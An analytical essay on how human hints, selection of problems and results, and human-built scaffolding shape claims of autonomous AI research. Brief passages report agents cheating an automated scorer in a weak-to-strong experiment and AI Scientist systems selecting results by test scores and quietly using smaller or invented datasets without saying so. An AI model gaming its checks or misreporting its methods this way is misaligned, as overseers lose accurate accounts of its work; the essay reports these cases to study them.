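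Bisht and colleagues also cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only 26%. A person could make a large difference to such an agent by asking, "Doesn't this result contradict your hypothesis?" But a program that sends the same question after every experiment might also make a large difference, and Zhang and colleagues' written predictions worked in roughly that way.

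### Expert guidance on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

A recent result in number theory shows how hard it can be to judge an expert's contribution from outside. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems, such as those that include the square root of a negative number. An object called the class group measures this failure. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. One of their predictions is that, for number systems with the square root of a negative number, the class group has on average exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity.

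In December 2026, Google DeepMind's agents, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved this. Mathematicians had known the corresponding result for three since 1971, but for five they had not even shown that the average was finite. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), the only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind. Pagano had also worked on Aletheia.

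Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes the two papers to Cogentic, DeepMind's multi-agent system, which Pagano guided. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) also reports that Cogentic generated the arguments. Both reports can be true even if the agents could not have succeeded alone. Pagano might have read drafts and asked about unclear steps, or might have told the agents which of several strategies to pursue for another month. On Feng and colleagues' scale for mathematics, the proof would be an A if Pagano only asked questions that added nothing essential, and a C if one of Pagano's suggestions made the proof possible.

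Cogentic also wrote formal versions of the main theorems, which the proof checker Lean accepted. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not who had the key idea.

Cogentic can do some research without an expert's guidance. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, describes six papers from November that involved no human input beyond the initial prompt. One gives a method of factoring whole numbers that is faster than any previously proved to work. These papers make it more plausible that Cogentic could have managed the Cohen–Lenstra proof alone, but it may still have needed help, and DeepMind presumably had some reason to involve a mathematician.

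### Running it again without the help

A company can test whether a guided run needed an intervention by saving the run's state just before the intervention and restarting from there several times, changing only the message the agents receive.

The non-expert has to read the log and write the advice themselves. If they only typed the expert's hint, the agents would read the same words and the company would learn almost nothing. Another AI model could also read the log and write the advice, which would be closer to what would happen if the researchers left.

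| What the agents receive | What success would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The run did not need the intervention |
| "Check your work and carry on" | It needed a reminder that a simple program could send |
| A non-expert's own advice | It needed a second look, but little knowledge of the field |
| Another AI model's advice | It needed advice that AI can supply |
| The expert's original hint, and nothing else works | It needed expertise that none of the substitutes had |

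A single rerun without the hint is not enough to show whether the agent needed it. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time still has about a one-in-six chance of failing five times in a row. To be 95% confident that the agent's success rate without the hint is below 10%, a company would need 29 reruns, all of them failures. It could afford that for an experiment that takes an afternoon, but it would be very expensive for a run that lasts weeks.

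The company would also have to test removing the interventions together, not just one at a time. If a researcher warned the agents about the same mistake on Monday and again on Thursday, deleting either message alone would change nothing, so each would look unnecessary even though deleting both might ruin the run. The agents must have no access to the finished result, which is difficult to ensure once it is public and later models have trained on it. DeepMind could still give the same version of Cogentic only the statement of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, with the same budget, but a future Gemini may reproduce the proof from its training data.

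For everyday work, OpenAI could learn more by picking a random tenth of its staff's four-to-eight-hour tasks and asking researchers not to intervene unless something dangerous happened. If agents succeeded on 65% of those tasks and 80% of the rest, the interventions would have added about 15 successes per 100 tasks, however many messages people had sent. Choosing the tasks at random would keep the comparison from being skewed by people stepping in mostly when a run is going badly. OpenAI would have to repeat the experiment with each new model, since the difference might be much smaller by the spring.

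## Human selection of problems, branches and results

Even if a company repeats a successful run without the hints and finds that the agents didn't need them, it may have picked that run out of a hundred. Outsiders can learn this only if the company says what else it tried.

### Selection before, during and after a run

The researcher who wondered about training order may have started with thirty questions and picked this one because it looked answerable on a single chip. When the models for three orderings were half trained, the researcher may have told the agents to drop two of them. When the reports from several runs came in, the researcher may have shown a manager only the report with a good result.

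The choice of problem affects how often runs succeed. Feng and colleagues write that successes on research-level mathematics were rare, and that finding them may take a good intuition for what an AI can do. The eigenweights paper and two others came from unexpected successes in a wider benchmarking effort, in which the AI made no progress by itself on most problems. For one of the other papers, the mathematicians gave the same prompt to several models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. Someone who read only these three papers would overestimate how often such prompts work.

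Human selection of branches mostly affects how much computing a run needs, as with the hint that cut a list of 32 approaches to four. Agents with enough computing power could test every branch. But if somebody drops the only branch that would have worked, the run fails and people may never find out why.

Choosing among finished results changes what other people believe the agents can do, but not what the agents did. This selection matters more in a research loop, because each cycle builds on the results somebody kept from the last one. If a kept result was due to chance, the work that depends on it is wasted.

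### The best of many runs

If each run succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a success rate of 2% and 100 runs, this is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%.

| Success rate per run | Chance of at least one success in 1 run | In 10 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
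| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If a company makes only one attempt and it succeeds, that is good evidence that its agents are reliable, because agents that succeed half the time are 25 times as likely to produce this result as agents that succeed 2% of the time. If the company instead shows the best of 100 attempts, the more reliable agents are only 1.15 times as likely to produce a success, so the result barely helps distinguish the two. Readers can't tell which case applies unless they know the number of attempts.

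Real runs are not fully independent. A hundred attempts at one problem with the same model share that model's weaknesses, so they may all fail even if the model solves 2% of such problems on average. The formula better fits a hundred attempts at a hundred different problems.

Selection can also make a result look bigger than it is. Suppose agents try 100 changes to a training method, none of which has any effect, and chance makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On average, the best of the 100 will appear to have gained about 1 point. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. Testing the winner again corrects it, because luck doesn't carry over to a fresh test. The changes that Karpathy's autoresearch loop kept passed such a test on a larger model, so they were probably not just the luckiest of the 700 it tried.

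Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes recent AI results in mathematics as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions. A single example is enough to establish this, because a proof stays correct however many failed attempts came before it. To predict whether research would continue without people, one also needs to know how many failures came with each success and who distinguished the successes from the failures.

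### 700 Erdős problems

Feng and colleagues tried to count the failures, because people tend to publicly report only successes. In December 2025 they gave Aletheia all 700 problems then marked as open in Thomas Bloom's database of Erdős's conjectures. Aletheia has a generator that writes solutions, a verifier that looks for errors and a reviser that tries to fix them. They repeat this until the verifier approves an answer or they reach a limit on attempts.

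| What remained | Number | Who did the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 | Bloom's database |
| Answers that might be correct | 212 | Aletheia's own verifier |
| Answers that people could clearly grade | 200 | Mathematicians, who found 12 ambiguous |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | Mathematicians, then specialists |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | Specialists |
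| Apparently new answers | 4 | Specialists, with outside experts and a search of the literature |

Aletheia made the largest cut without help, rejecting 488 of its attempts. But people then found that 137 of the 200 gradable answers (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. They had to check about 16 answers for each one that solved the intended problem, and 53 for each one that seemed new. Two of the four new answers solved only part of a problem, and the experts thought none of the four was worth a research paper by itself.

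Sorting the answers took people longer than the run itself, which lasted from December 2 to December 9. Most of the mathematicians who first graded Aletheia's answers weren't experts in the relevant areas. The team had them work quickly, at the risk of noisier judgments, so that a smaller group of specialists would have less to read. This first pass was essentially finished by December 21, and the specialists then reviewed the remaining answers carefully. If Aletheia had produced ten times as many answers of the same quality, the team would have had ten times as many to grade. Research of this kind could be self-sustaining in the weak sense only if the verifier improved as the number of answers grew.

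*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, explains why 13 out of 700, or 1.9%, should not be read as Aletheia's success rate. The 13 include cases in which Aletheia only found an existing solution in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. For example, Feng and colleagues found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one problem, apparently without the paper's authors realizing it. They concluded that many of the problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than hard. Aletheia would probably have had a lower rate on a list chosen for difficulty.

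The sources also disagree on how many of the answers were new. *From Solvers to Research* counts five new solutions and eight already in the literature, whereas Feng and colleagues count four and nine. They describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty, because somebody might still find an older solution. A system that sorted its own results would also have to search the literature, or it might announce known results as new.

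Selection also affects a comparison in the same study. Feng and colleagues gave Gemini Deep Think the 13 problems that Aletheia had already solved, so Aletheia's score on this set was guaranteed to be 13. Deep Think solved eight of them with about twice the computing power. It might have solved some of the other 687 problems, but nobody reported trying it on them. The comparison is good evidence that Deep Think could have produced many of the same results, but weak evidence about which system is better.

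### OpenAI's ten results and then 372

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, obtained with an unreleased version of its Astra model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that all ten came with proofs in Lean. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

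An account on the social network Mathstodon soon repeated a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten solutions, a success rate of 2% (theHigherGeometer, 2026). If the rumor is right and every attempt cost $2,000, the ten results cost $1 million, or $100,000 each. That is fifty times the advertised price, though it might still be cheap for a problem that had seen no progress in a decade. The rumor may be wrong, and OpenAI could have prevented it by publishing the number of problems it tried.

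In October, OpenAI did publish the number of problems attempted. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. The manuscripts therefore cover about 9% of the problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of all the problems attempted.

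People seem to have contributed little while the model worked. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI states in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours for every problem with a result. At least one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from this standard procedure, so the single prompt and the three hours may not apply to it.

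Much less is known about how people chose the problems and results. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it compiled the list of 4,000 problems or decided which attempts were good enough to release. Staff might have taken every open problem they could find, or left out those that looked hopeless. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and those ten may not be typical.

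Leech and colleagues note that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate. This counts against the suspicion that the list was full of easy, forgotten problems, though the ranking is only as good as the models' judgment.

People continued to sort the results after the release. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for advanced mathematics. Only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, so mathematicians would have to read the rest to find out which to trust.

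The August and October releases differ more in what they disclose than in what they achieved. The August release gives no success rate, so a reader could not tell from it whether the model solves most problems or 2% of them. The October release gives a rate, but only for OpenAI's list of problems, and a company could raise its rate by choosing easier ones.

### The AI Scientist's workshop papers

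The AI Scientist-v2 produces entire machine learning papers and, unlike its 2024 predecessor, does not need human-written code templates. In 2025 its developers, led by the Japanese company Sakana AI, chose three of its papers and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The workshop accepted one. The Sakana team described the papers as fully autonomous, which can be true of the research and writing even though people decided which papers the reviewers would see.

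The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. At that rate, three average papers have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance and about a 22% chance of no more than one. A single acceptance is therefore compatible with papers of average quality for the workshop, or somewhat below it. It was still a notable achievement for an AI system at the time, since reviewers judged one of its papers good enough to present. But it is weak evidence of the quality of the system's typical manuscript, because the developers submitted the ones they thought were best.

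A random sample of manuscripts would have been more informative. If the workshop had accepted three of ten randomly chosen papers, readers could have estimated how often the system met the workshop's standard without human selection. The developers could also have let the system choose which three papers to submit, which would have tested its ability to select as well as to write.

### AI systems as selectors

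In 2025 there was good reason to doubt that autonomous research systems would choose well which of their experiments to pursue or report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined how two of them, the AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, make these choices.

Machine learning researchers usually train a model on one part of their data, use a second part, the validation set, to choose between methods, and keep a third, the test set, for a final check. If they instead choose the method with the best test score, the winner's curse inflates that score, so the test no longer provides independent evidence.

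Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects from each system and found five candidate experiments in each project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and asked the system to choose again. They repeated each choice ten times. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates.

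| System | Chose the candidate with the best validation score | Chose the candidate with the worst validation score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2, original scores | 82% | 0% |
| AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores | 31.5% | 49% |
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 10% |

With the scores reversed, almost half of the AI Scientist-v2's picks were the candidate that looked worst on everything except the test. In a research loop, a system like this would tend to carry forward results that scored well by luck.

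The systems made other questionable choices. When asked to pick four benchmarks from a list of 20, Agent Laboratory took the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist-v2 chose evenly across levels of difficulty until Luo and colleagues showed it the best existing score on each benchmark. The share of its choices from the easiest level then rose from 18% to 47%. Both systems sometimes tested their methods on a smaller or invented dataset and did not mention this in the papers they wrote.

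These flaws reflect the scaffolding more than what AI can do. A programmer could fix the most serious one by hiding the test scores until the system had made its choice. The models behind both systems are also more than a year old. Still, nobody could have spotted the problem from a list of the systems' accepted papers, and it is hard to detect even by reading a paper. Luo and colleagues had an AI model check 200 projects, half of which had selected results by their test scores. Given only the paper, the model was right 53.5% of the time, little better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 70% of the time.

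### Choosing experiments with TasteVal

More recent evidence suggests that AI can take over some of the selection during a run. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Either the model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent ran the experiments in both cases, so that programming speed would not affect the comparison of scientific skill.

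Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. If the best human attempt needed 230 chip-hours to reach some result, Claude would have needed about 100. Using only the best human attempt on each task favors the experts, just as reporting only the best of 100 runs overstates an agent's usual performance. The typical expert was presumably further behind. Models' efficiency on the tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

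The TasteVal results are strong evidence that agents could select branches, as people have been doing. A researcher who drops two of three half-trained models to save chip time is using the skill that TasteVal measured, and a company may soon get better choices by leaving that decision to Claude. But people had already chosen the eight tasks, and a model that is excellent at deciding which experiment to run next can still be poor at noticing that the whole question isn't worth another month of work.

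The experts in TasteVal were also working on somebody else's tasks. Researchers who have spent years on one problem know which of its earlier results never held up, and might choose better on that problem than the experts did in TasteVal. But Claude might gain as much from a good record of the same history, so it would be worth testing both on longer projects rather than assuming that people would choose better.

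### Automatic checkers and human judges

If a program can reliably recognize successful runs, a low success rate only costs money. At a 2% success rate, agents need an average of 50 runs per success, and a company can pay for those runs without having a person review the 49 failures. Without such a program, a person has to judge every report. If each report takes an hour, each success requires an average of 50 hours of human work, and the total grows in proportion to the number of agents.

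Automatic verification is one reason that AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. Epoch AI includes a problem in its FrontierMath collection of open problems only if a computer can verify the solution, so that it can test many systems without people reading every proof. People still choose the problems. Working mathematicians propose them, and an editorial board decides whether they are interesting enough.

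A checker can only apply the standard somebody gave it. If a proof checker had started from Aletheia's reading of each Erdős problem, it would have accepted all 50 answers that missed the intended question. Leech and colleagues raised a similar concern about OpenAI's October release. When they wrote, nobody had confirmed that the statements proved in Lean matched the original problems. Somebody has to make that comparison, though it takes much less time than checking a proof.

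Even a small error rate is serious when good candidates are rare. Suppose a checker passes every good result and 1% of the bad ones. If 2% of 10,000 candidates are good, it passes 200 good results and 98 bad ones, so about a third of what it keeps is wrong. If only 0.1% are good, it passes 10 good results and about 100 bad ones. As agents try more speculative ideas, they therefore need a more accurate checker, or people will have to sort through more false successes.

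Checkers in AI research are weaker than proof checkers. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, a program that kept only the highest-scoring entries would have kept the ones that involved cheating.

Human judges can ask whether a result matters, but they are slow and they disagree, as the experts did over one of Aletheia's proofs in First Proof's first test. People were also needed to get the best total from Aletheia's two entries in that test. Feng and colleagues credit the entries with six correct solutions between them, but on three of those six problems only one of the two answers was right. Choosing one of the two answers at random for each problem would have given an average of 4.5 correct solutions.

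### Testing whether agents could select for themselves

A company can test whether agents could have made the selections that people made by comparing people's choices, agents' choices and random choices from the same pool. To test the selection of results, it might take 60 finished runs and select three by each method. It would then repeat all the selected experiments on a larger model, without anyone knowing how each had been chosen.

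If the lottery's picks held up as often as the others, human selection didn't improve the results. If people's picks held up 50% of the time, the agents' 40% and the lottery's 10%, the agents' improvement over the lottery would be three quarters as large as people's. Three picks each would be too few to distinguish such a difference from luck, so the company would have to repeat the exercise on many pools or let each side choose many more runs.

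An agent's choice of problems is harder to test, because an agent that chose only easy ones would have a high success rate. The company would need to fix a budget and have people judge the value of everything the agents found within it. It could also ask the agents to estimate, before starting, how likely they were to solve each problem. OpenAI could have done this with its 4,000 problems. If the model had picked the 400 it thought it was most likely to solve and solved 150 of them, compared with the 37 expected from a random 400, it would have shown some ability to predict which problems it could solve.

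That ability could save a lot of computing power, but it wouldn't show that the model could find 4,000 problems worth solving. Mathematicians have spent centuries recording such problems. An AI company that stopped using human researchers would start with the list of problems they left, and its agents might make good progress for months before anyone could tell whether they were able to extend the list.

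## Human-built scaffolding

If an AI company sent its researchers home, its agents would still have the software the researchers had built around the model. The research could continue only if that scaffolding continued to suit the work or the agents could build a replacement.

### How Aletheia's scaffolding works

In Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it and a reviser repairs it, in a loop. All three call the same Gemini model. If the verifier has approved no solution when the attempts run out, Aletheia gives no answer.

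Feng and colleagues noticed that Gemini recognized flaws it had missed while writing when they had it reread its final answer separately from the reasoning behind it. They suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look well supported. They designed the loop to compensate for this weakness.

Aletheia can also search the web, which reduces the number of papers it invents. The improvement came only after extensive training in using such tools, so part of the apparent benefit of scaffolding comes from a change in the model.

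Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level problems without any tools. Deep Think, Google's other agent on the same base model, scored lower at every amount of computing power tested. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the questions, but more than 82% of its answers were right. Withholding failed solutions is useful because mathematicians would otherwise have to read them.

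In the Erdős comparison, Deep Think solved 8 of Aletheia's 13 problems with about twice the computing power. This comparison is less informative because it included only problems Aletheia had solved. Feng and colleagues also gave Deep Think the prompts behind five research papers. With similar computing power, Deep Think matched or nearly matched Aletheia's contribution to three of them. It failed on the eigenweights queries and on the more important of two prompts for a paper about interacting particles.

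Deep Think has some machinery of its own for exploring several ideas in parallel, so the comparison shows the advantage of one design over another. The advantage over a bare model might be larger. Better models can also quickly exceed such gains. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Google cut the computing power Deep Think needed for a given olympiad score to about a hundredth.

### Reuse and upkeep

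Some scaffolding serves many problems and some serves only one. People may also have to keep working on it after they have built it.

| Scaffolding | What it can be used for | When people work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia's loop | Mathematics problems stated in words | Once, with occasional changes |
| Workspaces, shared forum and dashboard in the weak-to-strong experiment | Many machine learning problems | Once, with occasional changes |
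| Starting code for one kind of model | One research topic | Once for each topic |
| Scoring service in the weak-to-strong experiment | One problem | Once, then whenever agents find a way to cheat |
| Computing cluster | All experiments | Continuously |

Suppose engineers spend 2,000 hours building a system, and each run needs half an hour of upkeep. Over 100 runs, construction averages 20 hours per run, and the upkeep hardly matters. Over 100,000 runs, construction averages little more than a minute per run, but upkeep totals 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. A company with a fixed research staff can therefore spend many hours on construction but very few on upkeep per run.

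Starting code that people must write anew for each topic is a form of upkeep too.

### How much scaffolding contributes

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analyzed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems. Differences between models accounted for 53% of the variation in the agents' ability, and differences between scaffolds, the software around the models, accounted for 38%. The remaining 9% depended on how well a particular model and scaffold worked together. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, which makes it hard to tell whether a good result was due to the model or the scaffold.

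Bulut then looked at 35 runs in which every model was paired with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. Here the model's share was 81% and the scaffold's 14%, although with so few runs the scaffold's true share could be from 2% to 39%. On another test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the shares were 88% and 8%.

Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 scientific agent runs that found an even smaller effect. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) attributes 41.4% of the explained variation to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold. The study compared only two scaffolds, both simple, with three models of very different strength, so the scaffold had little chance to matter.

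Ríos-García and colleagues also tried a much stronger form of help, giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps improved results on tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as training a model to predict properties of materials. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution. The researchers conclude that better scaffolding alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning.

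None of these percentages measures what a model could do by itself. If every scaffold provided the same tools, scaffolding would explain none of the variation between agents, but a model without tools still couldn't run an experiment.

The choice of scaffold can also greatly affect a particular result. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's developers first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in their own scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then got much better results by running the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After seeing these results and correcting some grading errors, the developers declared the benchmark solved. Yet METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for Claude Code over METR's own scaffolds with the same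 model. Claude Code probably helped on CORE-Bench because the original scaffold had limited the model's performance.

Weaker models may depend more on good scaffolding. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety compared Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a scaffold that offers only a command line. The full-size GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with the command line and 54.7% with Codex. The smallest version rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, which nearly closed the gap between the two models.

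### The AI Scientist with and without templates

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, which can start from code that people have written or write its own.

In the template-based mode, people supply one or two example ideas and a working program that trains a small model and plots the results. The system proposes about 50 more ideas, edits the program to test them and writes papers about the results. The researchers prepared templates on three topics: small language models, the generation of simple two-dimensional data, and "grokking", in which a model suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has learned its training data.

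With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the model, 81 of 154 ideas led to a complete paper, at a cost of roughly $10–15 each. An automated reviewer gave these papers average scores of 2.9 to 3.4, depending on the template, where 5 means borderline acceptance at a leading conference. Llama-3.1 405B started from the same template code, but its papers averaged only 1.1 to 1.3.

In the template-free mode, the system writes the starting program itself and explores many variations of each experiment. It can therefore work on topics for which nobody has prepared any code. But people still designed the order of the research, which has four stages:

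1. Get a basic version working.
2. Tune its settings.
3. Run the main experiments.
4. Remove or change parts of the method to see which ones matter.

People also wrote the rules for ending each stage. Tuning, for example, ends only when the results have stabilized and the code has run on at least two datasets. The instructions list ten example datasets. For a paper on crop pests, the researchers picked the dataset themselves and steered the system toward practical applications. The system did not use a human-written template, but it still relied on more general human guidance.

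The paper that passed a workshop's peer review came from the template-free mode, which shows that by 2025 agents could write the starting code for some topics themselves. It does not show that the system does better without templates, because that mode also used newer models and the researchers had filtered its output.

### When a workflow gets in the way

Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment used no fixed workflow. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had required agents to propose an idea, write a plan, write the code, test it briefly, run the full training and analyze the results, always in that order. These agents did worse than agents that organized their own work. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, the fixed order made them run a large experiment too early. Agents without a fixed order first ran a small test of the assumption.

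Wen and colleagues saw this pattern in many development runs but did not test it at full scale. Other scaffolding did help. Agents made better use of one another's findings when the software copied every finding into each agent's workspace than when they had to search by keyword.

Aletheia's loop is also a fixed workflow, and it seems to have improved results, but it requires only that somebody check the proof and leaves the choice of mathematical approach to the model. A rule that corrects a known weakness may be worth having until the model no longer has that weakness. Once the model can make better research decisions on its own, rules about how to do research can hold it back. Removing old scaffolding may then be as useful as building more, and a company without researchers would need agents that could tell when to remove it.

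### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

Scaffolding is a program, so agents that are good at programming can write it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own scaffolding, starting with a command line and a tool for editing files. In each cycle, the system chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studied the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The system then gave the resulting agent a coding test and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

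After 80 cycles, the best agent scored 50% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added better editing tools, ways of handling long texts and a procedure for reviewing proposed solutions. The underlying model never changed, so the whole gain came from scaffolding, though the starting agent was deliberately simple and left plenty of room for improvement.

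The agents could not modify one important routine, which turned test results into instructions for the next change. People had designed it for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the system to two other tasks: predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and designing the rewards used to train a simulated robot. Its median score was zero on both. After people adapted the routine to these tasks, the median scores rose to 0.590 and 0.348.

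In the *Hyperagents* system, agents can rewrite this routine too. They reached 0.710 on the conference task and 0.372 on the robot task. These scores are slightly higher than those of the version people had adapted, but the differences are not statistically significant. The starting agent had scored zero on the conference task because it answered in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the right format. Still, the agents did engineering work that the earlier system had needed people to do.

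The skill also carried over to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad problems. The system's score rose from zero to 0.630 in 50 rounds with an improvement routine that agents had developed on the other two tasks, but stayed at zero with the original routine. Among other things, the agents had given themselves a record of which changes had helped and a memory for lessons from earlier attempts.

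| System | What agents could change | What people fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Their tools, instructions and workflow | The model, the tests, the choice of parents and the routine for proposing changes |
| *Hyperagents* | All of these, and the routine for proposing changes | The model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

Agents have started to take over some of the remaining parts. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators change along with the agents. This removes a fixed human standard, but it may let scores rise because the evaluators have become more lenient. Another survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), concludes that so far agents can improve their whole scaffolding only within set objectives, benchmarks and safety rules.

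Rewriting scaffolding is also only part of AI research. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagined agents that could rewrite the code for training their own model, but left this for later because of the cost. A system that improves the scaffolding around an unchanged model will probably run out of useful changes eventually.

### Instrument or research method?

Some scaffolding, such as Aletheia's web search and the shared forum in Anthropic's experiment, is like a laboratory instrument. An astronomer who discovers a comet gets the credit even if somebody else built the telescope, and the telescope keeps working after its builder retires.

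Human-built scaffolding can direct research, unlike a telescope, which leaves the astronomer to decide what to observe next. The AI Scientist's four stages, for example, determine when the system tunes a method and when it tests the method's parts. A supervisor might otherwise make those decisions.

Who built the scaffolding matters a great deal for deciding who deserves credit, but less for deciding whether the research could continue without its builders. Human researchers also learn their methods from other people, and they can later work without their teachers. A good rule in a program can likewise stay useful for years, until the research changes and the rule no longer fits.

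Two tests could show how serious this dependence is. A reuse test gives the system a new problem without letting anyone change the scaffolding. Aletheia nearly passed one at First Proof, although the team had written Aletheia's checking and formatting prompt to meet the organizers' standards. The Darwin Gödel Machine failed when it moved from coding to other tasks. The weak-to-strong setup would fail on most new problems until someone supplied a new way to score results, even if its forum and workspaces still worked.

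In a rebuild test, the agents work without the scaffolding and have only the model, a command line, a file editor and a computing budget. Suppose the original system solves 80% of a set of tasks and the bare agent solves 30%. If the agents build a replacement that solves 70% of new tasks of the same kind, they have recovered four fifths of what the human-built scaffolding added.

Agents might pass by remembering published code from their training data. That would be enough to replace a lost copy, but it would be little evidence that they could design scaffolding for unfamiliar research. The harder version of the test therefore starts with a problem on which the old scaffolding has already failed. The agents should also have to work out how to measure success, since people did that for them in both self-rewriting systems.

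Human-built scaffolding does little to weaken the case for self-sustaining research if it passes the reuse test on the kinds of problem that later cycles will bring. If it fails, the agents need to pass the rebuild test. The *Hyperagents* results make it plausible that agents can do this for tasks that already have a score, but there is much less evidence that they can for research in which nobody has yet decided what to measure.

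### The computers underneath

Most reports of autonomous runs leave out the people who keep the computers working. *Closing the Empirical Loop*, which describes AI agents carrying out psychology studies with human participants, does disclose that people launched and monitored the experiment by hand, while the later analysis and writing ran autonomously.

Agents may have very little information about the machines they depend on. The AI Scientist wrote in one of its papers that its experiments had run on V100 chips, but they had run on H100s. The system had no way to determine which chips it was using.

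Self-sustaining research, as defined here, can depend on technicians to replace broken chips but not on researchers to restart failed experiments. If a company runs 10,000 experiments a day, 1% of them fail, and each failure takes a researcher 15 minutes to fix, the repairs take 25 hours a day, or full-time work for about three people. With 100,000 experiments a day, the repairs would require about thirty people, unless agents learned to make them.

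## Measuring and disclosing human involvement

Restarting a crashed experiment and telling agents which experiment to try next might each take a researcher 15 minutes. So a company that reports only the total time its staff spent on a run leaves out most of what outsiders would want to know about their involvement.

### An example log

Suppose ten agents work for 120 hours, or 1,200 agent-hours, on a cheaper way to train a model. The company records all the time that people spent on this particular run:

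| Human input | Occasions | Minutes each | Total minutes | Share of human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task specification | 1 | 360 | 360 | 54% |
| Approvals | 9 | 2 | 18 | 3% |
| Technical rescues | 6 | 10 | 60 | 9% |
| Hints | 3 | 15 | 45 | 7% |
| Final selection of results | 1 | 180 | 180 | 27% |
| Total | | | 663 | 100% |

The 18 interventions took 123 minutes, or about 0.10 minutes per agent-hour. All human input took 663 minutes, or about 0.55 minutes per agent-hour. The company could truthfully publish either figure, although one is more than five times the other. Both leave out the time spent building the scaffolding. If this run's share of that time were 20 hours, the total would rise to 1.55 minutes per agent-hour.

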